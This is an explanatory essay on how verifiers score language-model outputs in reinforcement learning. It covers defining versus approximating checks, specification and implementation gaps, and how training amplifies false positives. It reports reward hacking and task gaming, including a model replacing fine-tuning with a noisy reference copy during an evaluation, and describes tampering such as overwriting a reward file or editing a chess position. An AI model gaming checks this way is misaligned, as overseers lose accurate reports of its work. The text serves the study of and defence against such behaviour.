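# When a verifier defines success and when it only approximates intent

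## Verifiers, reward and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a procedure gives the result a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results in machine learning, gives the example of a chess program that could get +1 for a win. A language model's action is a piece of text, so training needs a way to decide which texts to reward. A verifier, sometimes called a checker, is any procedure that does this by taking an output and returning a verdict or a score. It can be a few lines of code that compare a number with an answer key, a suite of software tests, or a second language model with grading instructions.

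Some verifiers define success, while others only approximate what their designers want. The rules of chess define what a win is, whereas a programmer writes software tests in the hope that software that passes them will also work. Training pushes a model towards whatever the verifier accepts, so the verifier's mistakes affect what the model learns.

### One step of training

Take a competition problem whose answer is 12. The prompt contains the problem and an instruction to put the final answer in a box. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, is best seen as a probability distribution over outputs: given the same prompt twice, it will usually write two different solutions. Training exploits that variety. DeepSeek-AI, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how the Chinese company trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, sampling 16 outputs for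 every question. A program finds the number in each box and compares it with the key. Suppose that four of the 16 outputs contain a 12. Those four get a reward of 1 and the other twelve get 0. (DeepSeek added a smaller matter, a reward for laying out the answer in the right format, which can be ignored here.)

The verdicts then have to become a push on the model. DeepSeek's algorithm compares each output with the rest of its group:

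advantage = (reward of this output − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 outputs pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update changes the model's parameters to make the passing outputs more probable and the failing ones less so. A cap on the effect of any single update and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model keep the change small. If all 16 outputs pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the verdicts contribute nothing to the update.

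At each of 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek used 32 questions and graded 512 outputs. That is more than five million outputs in total, far more than people could have graded by hand. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The training loop doesn't record why an output passed. A solution that reaches the correct answer, 12, through a false argument gets the same reward as a sound one, and the update makes the false argument more probable along with the answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), criticizes rewarding final answers mainly because it can teach a model to guess and then invent the reasoning.

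### From learned reward models to programs

An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gets its reward from a neural network called a reward model. People pick the better answer in each pair, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy then trains against the predicted score. This works for requests that no program can check, such as help with wording a difficult letter. But the reward model makes errors, and the policy can drift towards text that the reward model overrates.

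DeepSeek saw this happen with a reward model for helpfulness, which its engineers built from 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model, rather than people, judged the answers. It rated each pair four times with the order randomised, and the engineers kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long answers. Despite these precautions, during training against this model the reward rose while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems, fell.

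*Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of openly released language models, gave the alternative its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the RLHF loop but replaces the reward model with a program that returns a fixed reward (10 in the Tulu runs) if the output is correct and 0 otherwise. The training set held about 30,000 prompts: school word problems, competition mathematics, and instructions with constraints that code can check. The gains were modest. On the word problems, the smaller model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the larger one stayed at 93.5%. When the researchers added a reward model's scores to the program's rewards, the results got noisier, and they advised against it.

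Cost explains a good part of the move to RLVR. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that a program returns the same score every time, almost for free, with no second model to run. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) notes that RLVR also removes the need to collect human preferences and train a reward model. The other reason is trust, because a program that runs tests "can't be flattered", as the guide puts it. DeepSeek gave both reasons for keeping neural reward models out of its mathematics and coding tasks: the policy learns to exploit them in long runs, and retraining them is expensive. It did use them for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because more steps risked more exploitation.

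"Verifiable" is now taken to mean more than this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists proof checking, unit tests, database lookups and game results together as verifiable domains and says they are all free of reward-model error, except when an output passes verification without being correct. That exception is very large, because a deterministic program makes the same mistake every time it checks the same output. Wang and colleagues argue that people too often assume RLVR is robust when its signals are merely narrow. In the Tulu runs, which used a program in place of a reward model, the models' average score across a wide set of benchmarks usually fell as they moved further from their starting point, though they may have lost other skills rather than found holes in the checks.

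### A chess result and a sorting test

Two terms help explain how the items on that list differ. The *specification* is the written criterion of success that a verifier applies. The *intent* is what the people who set the task would accept as success if they were fully informed.

A verifier is *defining* when its specification settles what counts as success, so there is no separate standard that the specification could fail to capture. In chess, the specification is the rules, and a model that wins with moves no grandmaster would consider has still won. The code that applies the rules may have a bug, and a person may have wanted more from the game than a win, but neither problem means that the rules define winning incorrectly.

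*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a sorting task that researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by breeding variants and keeping those that pass the most tests. The tests measured whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. GenProg is an evolutionary method and involves no language model, but it follows the same loop of proposing solutions, checking them and keeping those that pass.

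The empty list is a *false positive*, an output that the verifier accepts although it fails the intent. An obvious repair is to also test that the output contains the same numbers as the input. A program could still pass by storing the sorted version of each tested list and looking it up, and it would fail on every other list. More tests would make this harder, but no finite suite covers every list. The people who set the task wanted a function that sorts any list. The suite is therefore an *approximating* verifier, one whose specification stands in for an intent that exists apart from it.

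A *false negative* is the opposite error, in which the verifier rejects an output that meets the intent. Suppose the function has to sort people by age, and the test compares the result with one stored list. If two people are both 40, a correct program that puts them in the opposite order from the list fails. *Tulu 3* describes a grader for competition mathematics that first looked for the final answer in a single prescribed format, which models often ignored. When the researchers let the grader look for the answer in three ways, reported scores rose by up to 10 points in some cases, presumably in large part because the stricter version had been marking right answers wrong.

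False negatives and false positives harm training in different ways. A false negative pushes the model away from a good output, and enough of them will slow learning or bias the model towards the tester's habits. A false positive rewards an output nobody wanted, which the model can then learn to produce.

Sorting has an exact one-line mathematical definition, but the GenProg verifier was approximate because it ran a handful of tests instead of applying that definition. Whether a verifier is exact or approximate therefore depends on what it checks, not on the subject, so readers can't tell from a list of "verifiable domains" which kind of verifier a training run used.

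### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

In reward hacking, a policy earns reward through false positives, which are outputs that the verifier accepts but that do not fulfil the intent. The idea is older than language-model training. Google DeepMind (2020) called it "specification gaming", defined as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, and compared it to a student who copies homework to get the right answers.

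*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, which occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy reward function leads to poor performance on the true one. A proxy is *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This definition depends on a policy's average reward. Suppose a model solved 50 problems in 100 honestly before training, and afterwards solves 80 honestly and gets 10 more past the tests with stored answers. Its true performance has improved, so by the average-based definition nothing has gone wrong yet. Judged output by output, however, it hacked the reward ten times. Judging individual outputs is more useful for comparing verifiers, because it reveals a hole in a check as soon as a model starts to exploit it.

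People disagree more about when reward hacking happens. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two meanings of the term. The first is exploiting a flawed reward during training, as when a boat in a racing game learns to spin in circles collecting power-ups because this scores well. The second, which the essay calls task gaming, is cheating by a finished model on a task given in a prompt. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what the script did. After some failed attempts, the model replaced the fine-tuning with a copy of the reference model plus random noise. METR was testing the model, not training it, so there was no reward to earn.

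Exploiting a reward in training and gaming a task often go together, but either can happen without the other. A model that learns to flatter because its reward model favoured flattery has exploited a reward without cheating on any stated task. Conversely, experiments have produced task gaming by training models on documents *about* reward hacking, and even by training with perfectly accurate verdicts. METR uses "reward hacking" in the broad sense, though it accepts the distinction. In a footnote quoted in the discussion under *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, it says that a model gets no reward for its evaluation scores, and it takes the cheating as evidence of what the model learned in training. The essay's author thinks the results don't establish this, because a model might equally have learned persistence from sound rewards and carried it too far. The author would use "reward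 hacking" only for exploiting a reward in training. Some researchers who prefer the broad usage find it odd that the same behaviour in the same environment should have a different name depending on whether anyone trained on the score.

Usage is mostly moving toward a broad sense of "reward hacking". *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, defines it as pursuing the measured score without doing the intended work, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) applies the term to finished models throughout. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses it for four mechanisms, ranging from exploiting a learned reward to neglecting any unmeasured quality.

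From here on, "reward hacking" means only that a policy is rewarded during training for behaviour that does not meet the intent. Exploits by finished models are still useful evidence, because a model that exploits a gap in a test suite at deployment shows what that test suite would have rewarded in training. They are much weaker evidence of where the behaviour came from. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero on identical tasks. It calls this strong evidence of an association between reinforcement learning and reward hacking, while *EvalSafetyGap* calls the same comparison suggestive. "Suggestive" seems right, because the two models share a base model but differ in more than their reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 also went through instruction training that R1-Zero skipped.

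### Verifier's law

If training needs verdicts by the million, then tasks with good verifiers should fall to AI first. The researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), turned this into a rule: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and the one rises in proportion to the other. Wei starts from the observation that many tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and a moment to check. People can also widen the difference by working in advance, for instance by preparing an answer key, or test cases with ample coverage for a coding problem. Wei's law then breaks "verifiable" into five conditions:

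1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict correlates as tightly as possible with the quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

In support, Wei observes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks.

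The law does account for bad verifiers, because its fourth condition concerns how closely the verdict tracks real quality. The GenProg case shows how important that condition is, since the other four were met. Everyone agrees what a sorted list is, the tests were quick, many could run side by side, and the number of tests passed gave a graded score. The search still ended with a program that sorts nothing. When the verdict doesn't track quality, a fast and scalable check makes matters worse, because the search can try more candidates and so reach the loophole sooner.

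Wei treats noise as a matter of degree and places sudoku and a well-tested coding problem on the same scale. But how well a check correlates with human judgement depends on the outputs being checked, and training changes which outputs the model produces. A check that agrees with human judgement on a model's early attempts may agree much less on its later ones. This can't happen when the verifier defines success, because its verdict is the only standard. That is a reason to think the two kinds of verifier differ in kind, not just in degree.

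Published training runs can test whether knowing if a verifier defines success or only approximates intent helps predict where reward hacking will appear. Two sources give reasons to doubt that it does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* implies, through its list, that every program that returns a deterministic verdict belongs in the same class, in which case a chess result and a test suite should behave alike. Wang and colleagues reach a similar but more pessimistic conclusion. They hold that every evaluator is a compressed stand-in for what people want, and that the source of the reward is not the core of the problem.

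## Three gaps between what people want and what gets rewarded

In their objection, Wang and colleagues treat "what people want" as a single thing. Most requests involve at least two things people want, then a written criterion, then a program that applies it. Errors can enter at each step.

Suppose, to take an invented case, that the manager of a hospital ward asks a model for next week's nursing rota, and that developers train the model on thousands of similar requests. Four things form a chain:

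- The *purpose* is the further reason for wanting success at the task, which here is safe care for patients.
- The *intent* is what the manager would accept as a workable rota if fully informed about it.
- The *specification* is a pair of written rules: every shift has three nurses, and no nurse works more than five shifts a week.
- The *implementation* is a script that reads the rota from a spreadsheet, counts the names and returns 1 or 0, along with the files and the machine it depends on.

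A rota can be workable while patients come to harm because the ward has run out of a drug. This is a *purpose gap*, a mismatch between purpose and intent. A rota can also satisfy both rules but send a nurse straight from a night shift into a day shift, which the manager would never accept. This is a *specification gap*, a mismatch between intent and specification. The script may also count "A. Khan" and "Khan, A." as two people and pass a shift that has only two nurses, which is an *implementation gap*. The implementation gap also covers *tampering*, in which a model earns reward by changing the verifier, its inputs or its surroundings, for instance by overwriting the file where the script stores its verdict.

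Reward hacking exploits the specification gap or the implementation gap. A purpose gap is different because the model did the task properly, but the task didn't help enough.

### How the errors add up

For any output, let U = 1 if it matches the intent, S = 1 if it meets the specification, and V = 1 if the running check accepts it. Each is 0 otherwise. A false positive is an output with V = 1 and U = 0.

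Every false positive either breaks the specification or meets it. If it breaks the specification, the running check has accepted something that the written rules exclude, so V = 1 and S = 0. If it meets the specification, the written rules have let through something the requester would reject, so S = 1 and U = 0. There is no other possibility, which gives an upper limit:

P(V = 1, U = 0) ≤ P(V = 1, S = 0) + P(S = 1, U = 0)

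P means the share of all a model's outputs, whereas statisticians often use "false-positive rate" for a share of the bad outputs only. The first quantity on the right is the implementation term and the second is the specification term. The inequality holds for every model, but one model's numbers do not apply to another, because each model produces a different mix of outputs.

Suppose that the model writes 1,000 rotas and that somebody very patient works out all three values for each:

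| Manager would accept it (U) | Meets both rules (S) | Script accepts it (V) | Number of rotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 560 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 240 |

The script accepts 700 rotas, and 130 of them are false positives. Of those 130, 90 meet the rules and 40 don't. The false-positive rate is therefore 13%. The implementation term is 5%, because 50 rotas break a rule and still pass. The specification term is 10%, because 100 rotas meet the rules but would not work on the ward.

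The terms add up to 15% because two errors sometimes cancel. In ten cases, a nurse had volunteered for a sixth shift, which the manager welcomed but the rules forbade. The script missed the violation because the nurse's name was spelled two ways. In ten others, the script misread the file and rejected a rota that was bad for a different reason. The same reasoning applies to false negatives. Here the script rejects 50 good rotas, and the corresponding limit is 70.

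A perfect script would make V equal to S. It would remove 40 of the 130 false positives but add ten bad rotas that were previously rejected because of the misreading, leaving 100.

The outputs and the script stay the same, but the request now comes from a puzzle magazine that wants any rota satisfying the two rules and nothing more. U therefore equals S by stipulation, and the specification term is zero. The false positives fall to 50. Forty of them were false positives before, and the other ten are the rotas with the volunteers, which the manager would have been glad to have. The implementation term is still 5%, because a defining verifier removes only the specification term.

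If the hospital adopted the magazine's request to improve its figures, the 90 unworkable rotas would stop counting as false positives, but the ward still couldn't use them. The error would move to the purpose gap, which the inequality leaves out. Including that gap requires a fourth value, W, for whether an output serves the purpose. The limit on outputs that pass the check without serving the purpose then gains a third term, P(U = 1, W = 0).

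Real verifiers need a separate repair for each gap. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can keep building on their own code, has to run programs that the agent wrote, so it treats them as possibly hostile. Some of its safeguards protect the implementation. The verifier rebuilds the program from source instead of using a finished file in the agent's workspace. It runs the program under an account that cannot write the reward file or read the expected outputs, and it ends the agent's processes before computing the reward.

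Other safeguards tighten the specification. In a task about web page layout, one display setting is correct for most elements. A program that always printed that setting could score well on a lenient test, so the designers give credit for an element only if all its layout values are right. Another task is to build a Lua interpreter, a program that runs code written in the Lua programming language. Its tests include Lua programs that must stop with an error, because otherwise an interpreter that ignored every error could pass. Stricter tests and a locked reward file prevent different exploits, so neither can replace the other.

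In 56 of the tasks, the designers also cut the agent off from the public internet so that it can't get the work from elsewhere. Borrowed work could meet the specification but not the intent, if the intent is for the agent to do the job itself. The restriction makes such outputs harder to produce, but it doesn't close the gap between the specification and the intent.

### Cakes, trials and bets

The difference between a verifier that defines success and one that only approximates intent has a close parallel in political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) sorts procedures by whether the right outcome has an "independent criterion," a standard that exists before the procedure and separately from it.

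In what Rawls calls perfect procedural justice, there is an independent criterion for a fair outcome and a procedure that is sure to meet it. If several people want to divide a cake equally, one of them can cut it and take the last piece. The cutter then makes the pieces equal to avoid ending up with a small one. Imperfect procedural justice has an independent criterion but no procedure that always meets it. A criminal trial should convict defendants if and only if they committed the crime, but no set of legal rules guarantees that. Pure procedural justice has no independent criterion. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the resulting distribution of money is fair, whatever it is.

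A defining verifier is like the bets, and most approximating verifiers are like the trial. Rawls points out that a court can follow the law carefully, conduct the case properly and still convict an innocent person. That conviction is a false positive caused by the specification gap alone, because the implementation worked perfectly. If a bribed juror caused the conviction, it would come from an implementation gap.

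The specification term is zero for both the bets and the cake, but for different reasons. The bets have no standard of success apart from the procedure, so the procedure can't fall short of one. The cake is less obvious because it does have a separate standard, equal shares, and the procedure meets it only if the cutter can cut evenly and wants as large a piece as possible. A cutter who isn't hungry might not try to cut evenly. A verifier of this kind still only approximates intent, so its developers need an argument that the specification matches the intent. Rawls thinks perfect procedures are rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

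Pure procedural justice also requires that the bets actually take place. A distribution of money isn't fair just because fair bets could have led to it, since they could have led to almost any distribution. In the same way, a model that edits a chess file to show a checkmate has exploited an implementation gap rather than won, even if legal moves could have produced the position.

### Rules that create what they judge

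Searle's distinction between regulative and constitutive rules, in *Constitutive Rules*, explains why the rules of chess leave no independent criterion when the rules for the rota do. Regulative rules govern behaviour that already exists, while constitutive rules make new behaviour possible. Kwak (2017), in *What's in a Game?*, an article comparing law with games, illustrates the difference with driving. People can understand road travel without knowing which side of the road to keep to, but they can't understand chess without knowing its rules. Kwak also quotes Searle's observation, from an earlier book, that a rule for checkmate reads almost like a definition of the word. Searle's general formula for constitutive rules is "X counts as Y in context C", as when a certain position counts as checkmate in a game of chess.

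Any verifier can create a status in this way. In a given training run, a rota that passes the script counts as worth a reward of 1, and the developers can attach that status to anything they like. But the ward manager never wanted the status. Searle separates institutional facts, which depend on systems of rules, from brute facts, which don't. Rules can settle who wins at chess because a win is an institutional fact, but no rule about what counts as a good rota will change the brute fact that a nurse is exhausted after two shifts in a row.

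A game's purpose doesn't supply a hidden standard either. Kwak discusses the legal philosopher Andrei Marmor, who argues that the human needs behind chess don't determine its rules, because many other games could have satisfied the same wish for competitive play. A sponsor who finds a win dull has a reason to propose different rules or pay for a different game, but no grounds for recording the win as a loss.

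### A scorer whose rulings are final

Even where rules settle success, the verdict on a particular game can be wrong. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines a game whose players at first keep score themselves and then appoint an official scorer, whose rulings are final. The players' own counts no longer affect the result, and in a sense "the score is what the scorer says it is". But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If a drunk or careless scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though the ruling is wrong.

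Hart contrasts this with a different game, "scorer's discretion", in which the scorer cannot make a mistake because the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. Hart adds that cricket survives the occasional bad ruling, but if the scorer abandons the rule and the players go along with it, they are no longer playing cricket.

A verifier in training is like the official scorer in an ordinary game. Its verdict is final in that the model gets the reward and the update follows, but the verdict settles only V and doesn't change S. Success would be whatever the code returns only if developers were playing scorer's discretion. In that case, a model that overwrote its reward file would have succeeded at the task, and hardly any developers would agree that it had.

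Another legal philosopher, Ronald Dworkin, distinguished two kinds of discretion that are easy to confuse, as Shiner (2011) recounts in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*. Officials can have discretion because nobody may review their decision, or because no standard binds it. Dworkin's example is a sergeant choosing men for a patrol. If the lieutenant orders him to take the five most experienced, he can choose wrongly even if nobody ever checks. If the order is to pick any five, no standard governs which men he picks. Shiner rejects Dworkin's use of this contrast against Hart's account of judges, but the contrast is sound and applies directly to verifiers, whose verdicts may be answerable to a standard even when nobody reviews them.

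### A test to apply before seeing results

Together, these ideas give a way to classify a verifier in advance. Suppose the code works as specified and accepts an output that the requester, fully informed, rejects. The verifier only approximates intent if there is a standard by which the requester is right, and it defines success if there is no such standard.

The condition that the code works excludes bugs, which any verifier can have. The standard must also concern success at the task. A manager who rejects a rota with back-to-back shifts can say that it isn't workable, and the request was for a workable rota. The bored sponsor can say only that winning was less exciting than expected, which isn't a complaint about success at the task.

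The line between intent and purpose isn't always this clear, and that is the test's weakest point. A developer could describe a task so narrowly that almost any complaint would be about the purpose rather than the intent, as the hospital would if it adopted the magazine's puzzle. The best protection is to settle what the requesters would accept before anyone sees the model's outputs.

It also helps to ask what people would do after an unwelcome surprise. If the organisers of a game change a rule because of an ugly tactic, the change normally applies only to future games, and players who already won with that tactic keep their wins. If programmers add a test because a faulty program passed the old ones, they conclude that the program was broken all along and that the earlier pass was a mistake.

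Some requests leave the intent itself unsettled. Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park, made by people who were thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles. When a child arrives with an electric toy car, the rule-makers have to make a new decision, because they never weighed this child's fun against a quiet park. Hart calls this a "relative indeterminacy of aim". For an output like the toy car, U has no value until somebody chooses, so the inequality covers only the outputs on which the intent is settled. A careful count would list the rest separately. The verifier still only approximates intent in these cases, because the choice will depend on considerations that the written rule doesn't contain.

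### Is every verifier a proxy?

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on coding agents by Alibaba's Qwen Team, argues that every verifier anyone can build is a proxy for human intent, which implies that no verifier defines success. Nobody can measure intent directly, and people often can't state everything they expect until a counterexample shows them what they left out. Training then widens the gap, because the model learns to exploit the differences between proxy and intent. The Qwen Team therefore regards reward hacking as inevitable under sustained optimisation and argues that developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers as models improve.

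In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors goes further, arguing that intent unfolds over time rather than staying fixed. On this view, each hack by a stronger model exposes a part of the intent that nobody had managed to put into words.

The argument can extend to board games. The program that scores a game of Go runs on a physical computer, and a sufficiently capable model might break into it. People also usually want more from a Go-playing system than wins.

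Each of these points is right about one of the gaps, but using the word "proxy" for all three obscures their differences. Unstated expectations create a specification gap. They are a serious problem for the ward manager, but it is hard to name an unstated expectation about what counts as winning at chess. The possibility of a break-in is an implementation gap, because under the rules of Go the intruder hasn't won. Wanting more than a win is a purpose gap. If that is the complaint, the developers set the wrong task, and a better verifier for the same task wouldn't help.

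The author's remark about unfolding intent also combines two situations. GenProg's empty list exposed an expectation that nobody had written down but that was already settled, since nobody had to think about whether an empty list was acceptable. With the toy car, the rule-makers had not settled their intent and had to decide. Intent shifts only in undecided cases, which will be much more common in some tasks than in others.

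The Qwen Team also cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. It implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. "Sorts every list correctly" is such a property. The team takes this as independent support for the view that a perfect verifier is out of reach, which is true of a verifier that must judge every program. But the theorem starts from an exactly defined property. The mathematical definition of sorting can match the intent completely, so that S equals U, and the theorem still implies that no running check can match S for every program. This limits implementations and has no bearing on whether the specification captures what people want.

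Developers can respond to this limit by replacing the exact definition with a finite set of tests, which moves the error into the specification gap. Or they can require a proof with each program, which will exclude some correct programs but need not let any incorrect ones through.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training with verifiers that check proofs about programs. It takes nearly the opposite view to the Qwen Team's, holding that such verifiers "decide correctness" and are unusually trustworthy sources of reward. On one benchmark, DafnyBench, the success rate on problems held out from training rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. Yet the reward also included an integrity audit that could overrule the verifier, which is useful only if an output can pass the verifier and still be a failure. "Correctness" here means that the program meets a formal statement,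 which may not express what somebody wanted.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, also divides verifiers into kinds, but differently. It ranks learned verifiers, which are models, below programs that run a mechanical check, because a learned verifier's soundness is "empirical rather than guaranteed". This is a good reason to expect larger implementation gaps from learned verifiers, but it is weak evidence about specification gaps. For example, GenProg's tests were mechanical, yet they accepted a program that sorted nothing.

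To judge whether a coding task will give trustworthy rewards, the Qwen Team checks separately whether the instruction expresses the intended task and whether the tests match the instruction. In one task, taken from a public software project, the whole instruction was "do-while loop", a construct that repeats a piece of code. The tests also required several operators that the instruction never mentioned, so a correct do-while loop would fail. Another task referred the reader to comments in a private Slack channel. The specification gap therefore has two parts, one between the intent and the instruction and one between the instruction and the tests, and separating them shows developers whether to rewrite the instruction or the tests.

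The Qwen Team's claim is convincing for the software work the team studies, since tests nearly always check only some of what people want the software to do. It doesn't hold for every verifier, because people sometimes want exactly what a set of rules defines.

### How one domain can fall into both classes

Because the test depends on the request, the same check can be defining in one setting and approximating in another:

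| Check | Defining if the request is to | Approximating if the request is to |
|---|---|---|
| Two rules for a rota | solve a magazine puzzle | staff a ward |
| The result under the rules of chess | win the game | give a beginner an instructive game |
| A proof checker's verdict on a formal statement | prove that statement | prove the theorem somebody meant it to express |
| A programming contest's tests | score points in the contest | write a program that works on every permitted input |

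Even when a verifier defines success, the request has to be exact enough. For example, someone who asks for a win at Go has to say which rules to use.

The programming contest is the easiest case to misjudge, because the same tests can define success in the contest and only approximate it in training. Suppose the contest's rules award the points to any program that passes the judges' tests. A contestant whose program would fail on an input the judges didn't think of still keeps the points, and the rules give an observer no grounds to object. Now suppose a company uses the same problems and tests to train a model to write correct programs. The problem statement asks for a program that handles every permitted input, and the company would reject one that doesn't. The contest's rules don't determine what counts as success here, because the intent that matters is that of the people who set the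 training task.

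## How training finds and amplifies a verifier's errors

The hospital script wrongly accepted 13% of the rotas in the worked example, but training can change that figure. A verifier that wrongly accepts one output in a hundred before training can end up rewarding mostly failures, even though its code has not changed.

### The end point of an ideal run

Many training recipes, including DeepSeek's, reward the model for passing the verifier's check and penalise it for drifting from a reference copy. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference copy, averaged over the trained model's outputs.

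For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the old probability of an output y, π(y) the new probability, r(y) the reward and β the weight of the penalty. Training looks for the π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

while the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short solution. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

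r(y) − β (log[π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

where λ is a constant that keeps the total at 1. Solving for π(y), and collecting everything that doesn't depend on y into one constant, gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

The new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β).

With a pass/fail reward, that last factor is exp(1/β) for outputs that pass and 1 for outputs that fail. The probabilities of all passing outputs grow by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. A *hack* here is a false positive that the verifier accepts every time. If the old model wrote 20 correct answers for every hack, the new model does too.

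*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β shrinks, the trained model approaches the original model with its failing outputs filtered out. To reach a 90% pass rate, a model that starts at 10% needs a β of about 0.23, and one that starts at 50% needs about 0.45. The relative probabilities of the passing outputs are the same for every β.

### An easy prompt and a hard one

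Take two invented prompts. The model answers the easier one correctly 20% of the time and the harder one 0.1% of the time, and it writes a hack 1% of the time on both. If β is 0.1, exp(1/β) is about 22,000, and the ideal run ends as follows:

| Output | Easier prompt, before | Easier prompt, after | Harder prompt, before | Harder prompt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 95.2% | 0.1% | 9.1% |
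| Hack | 1% | 4.8% | 1% | 90.5% |
| Rejected | 79% | 0.02% | 98.9% | 0.4% |

Before training, the verifier wrongly accepted 1% of outputs on each prompt, so an audit would have found it equally reliable on both. After training, hacks made up about 5% of passes on the easier prompt and about 91% on the harder one. In general, if the model initially produces a correct answer with probability c and a hack with probability h, hacks make up h ÷ (h + c) of the passes after training.

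Hacking should therefore concentrate on tasks that are hard for the model, as long as hacks become rare more slowly than correct answers do. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that when a policy can modify its verifier, hacking succeeds most readily where legitimate reward is scarce.

A defining verifier could also help in this formula, because it has no specification gap and h therefore includes only bugs and tampering. But if the model can never do the task properly, c is zero and every pass will be a hack, however exactly the rules define success.

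Training can't amplify a hack that the model never produces, but this is weak protection in a large run. DeepSeek graded more than five million outputs, so a hack with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each output would turn up about five times, even if training never made it more likely.

### Why a graded score is riskier than a pass

On the harder prompt, correct answers also became about 90 times more common. If a pass/fail verifier accepts every correct answer, the ideal run can never make correct answers rarer, because it multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, which is at least 1.

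A graded score lacks this protection. Suppose a reward model scores a correct answer at 1 and overrates a bad one at 2. With β at 0.2, the optimum raises the bad answer's probability relative to the correct one's by a factor of about 148. The optimum itself therefore favours the error, and does so more strongly as β shrinks.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2023, when reward models were the usual source of reward. As training pushed harder on a proxy reward model, the proxy's score kept rising while the "true" score peaked and then fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the true score came from another fixed reward model standing in for people, so the result applies to human judgement only by inference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) restates the finding that the true score at first grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence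 before declining.

Later work studies where that point lies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* argues that it must depend on how many human comparisons were used to build the proxy, and studies how much divergence to allow for a given amount of data. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that for any amount of information about the true reward, some proxy improves on current performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. It also finds that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information.

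These results explain some of the appeal of pass/fail rewards, but not why correctness can fall under a pass/fail verifier. In the ideal run, correctness can't fall if the verifier accepts every correct answer. For it to fall, the ratio of hacks to correct answers has to change.

### What moves the ratio

Some recipes drop the KL penalty. Dymetman notes that every distribution over passing outputs then earns the maximum reward, so a model that writes only hacks scores as well as one that writes only correct answers. Which distribution the model learns depends on the path training takes. Keeping the penalty doesn't fully solve this. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes a model towards a few outcomes, and that the penalty only opposes this push.

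One influence on the path is how common each output is at the start. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work through a prompt with three possible responses: one correct, one hack and one that the verifier rejects. Each response has its own adjustable parameter. If training simply climbs towards a higher pass rate, the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct answers changes at the rate

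(1 − pass rate) × (probability of the hack − probability of the correct answer)

The hacked share would drift from 5% towards 0% on the easier prompt and from 91% towards 100% on the harder one. The model generates its own training data, so whichever kind of passing output it writes more often also gets more reinforcement.

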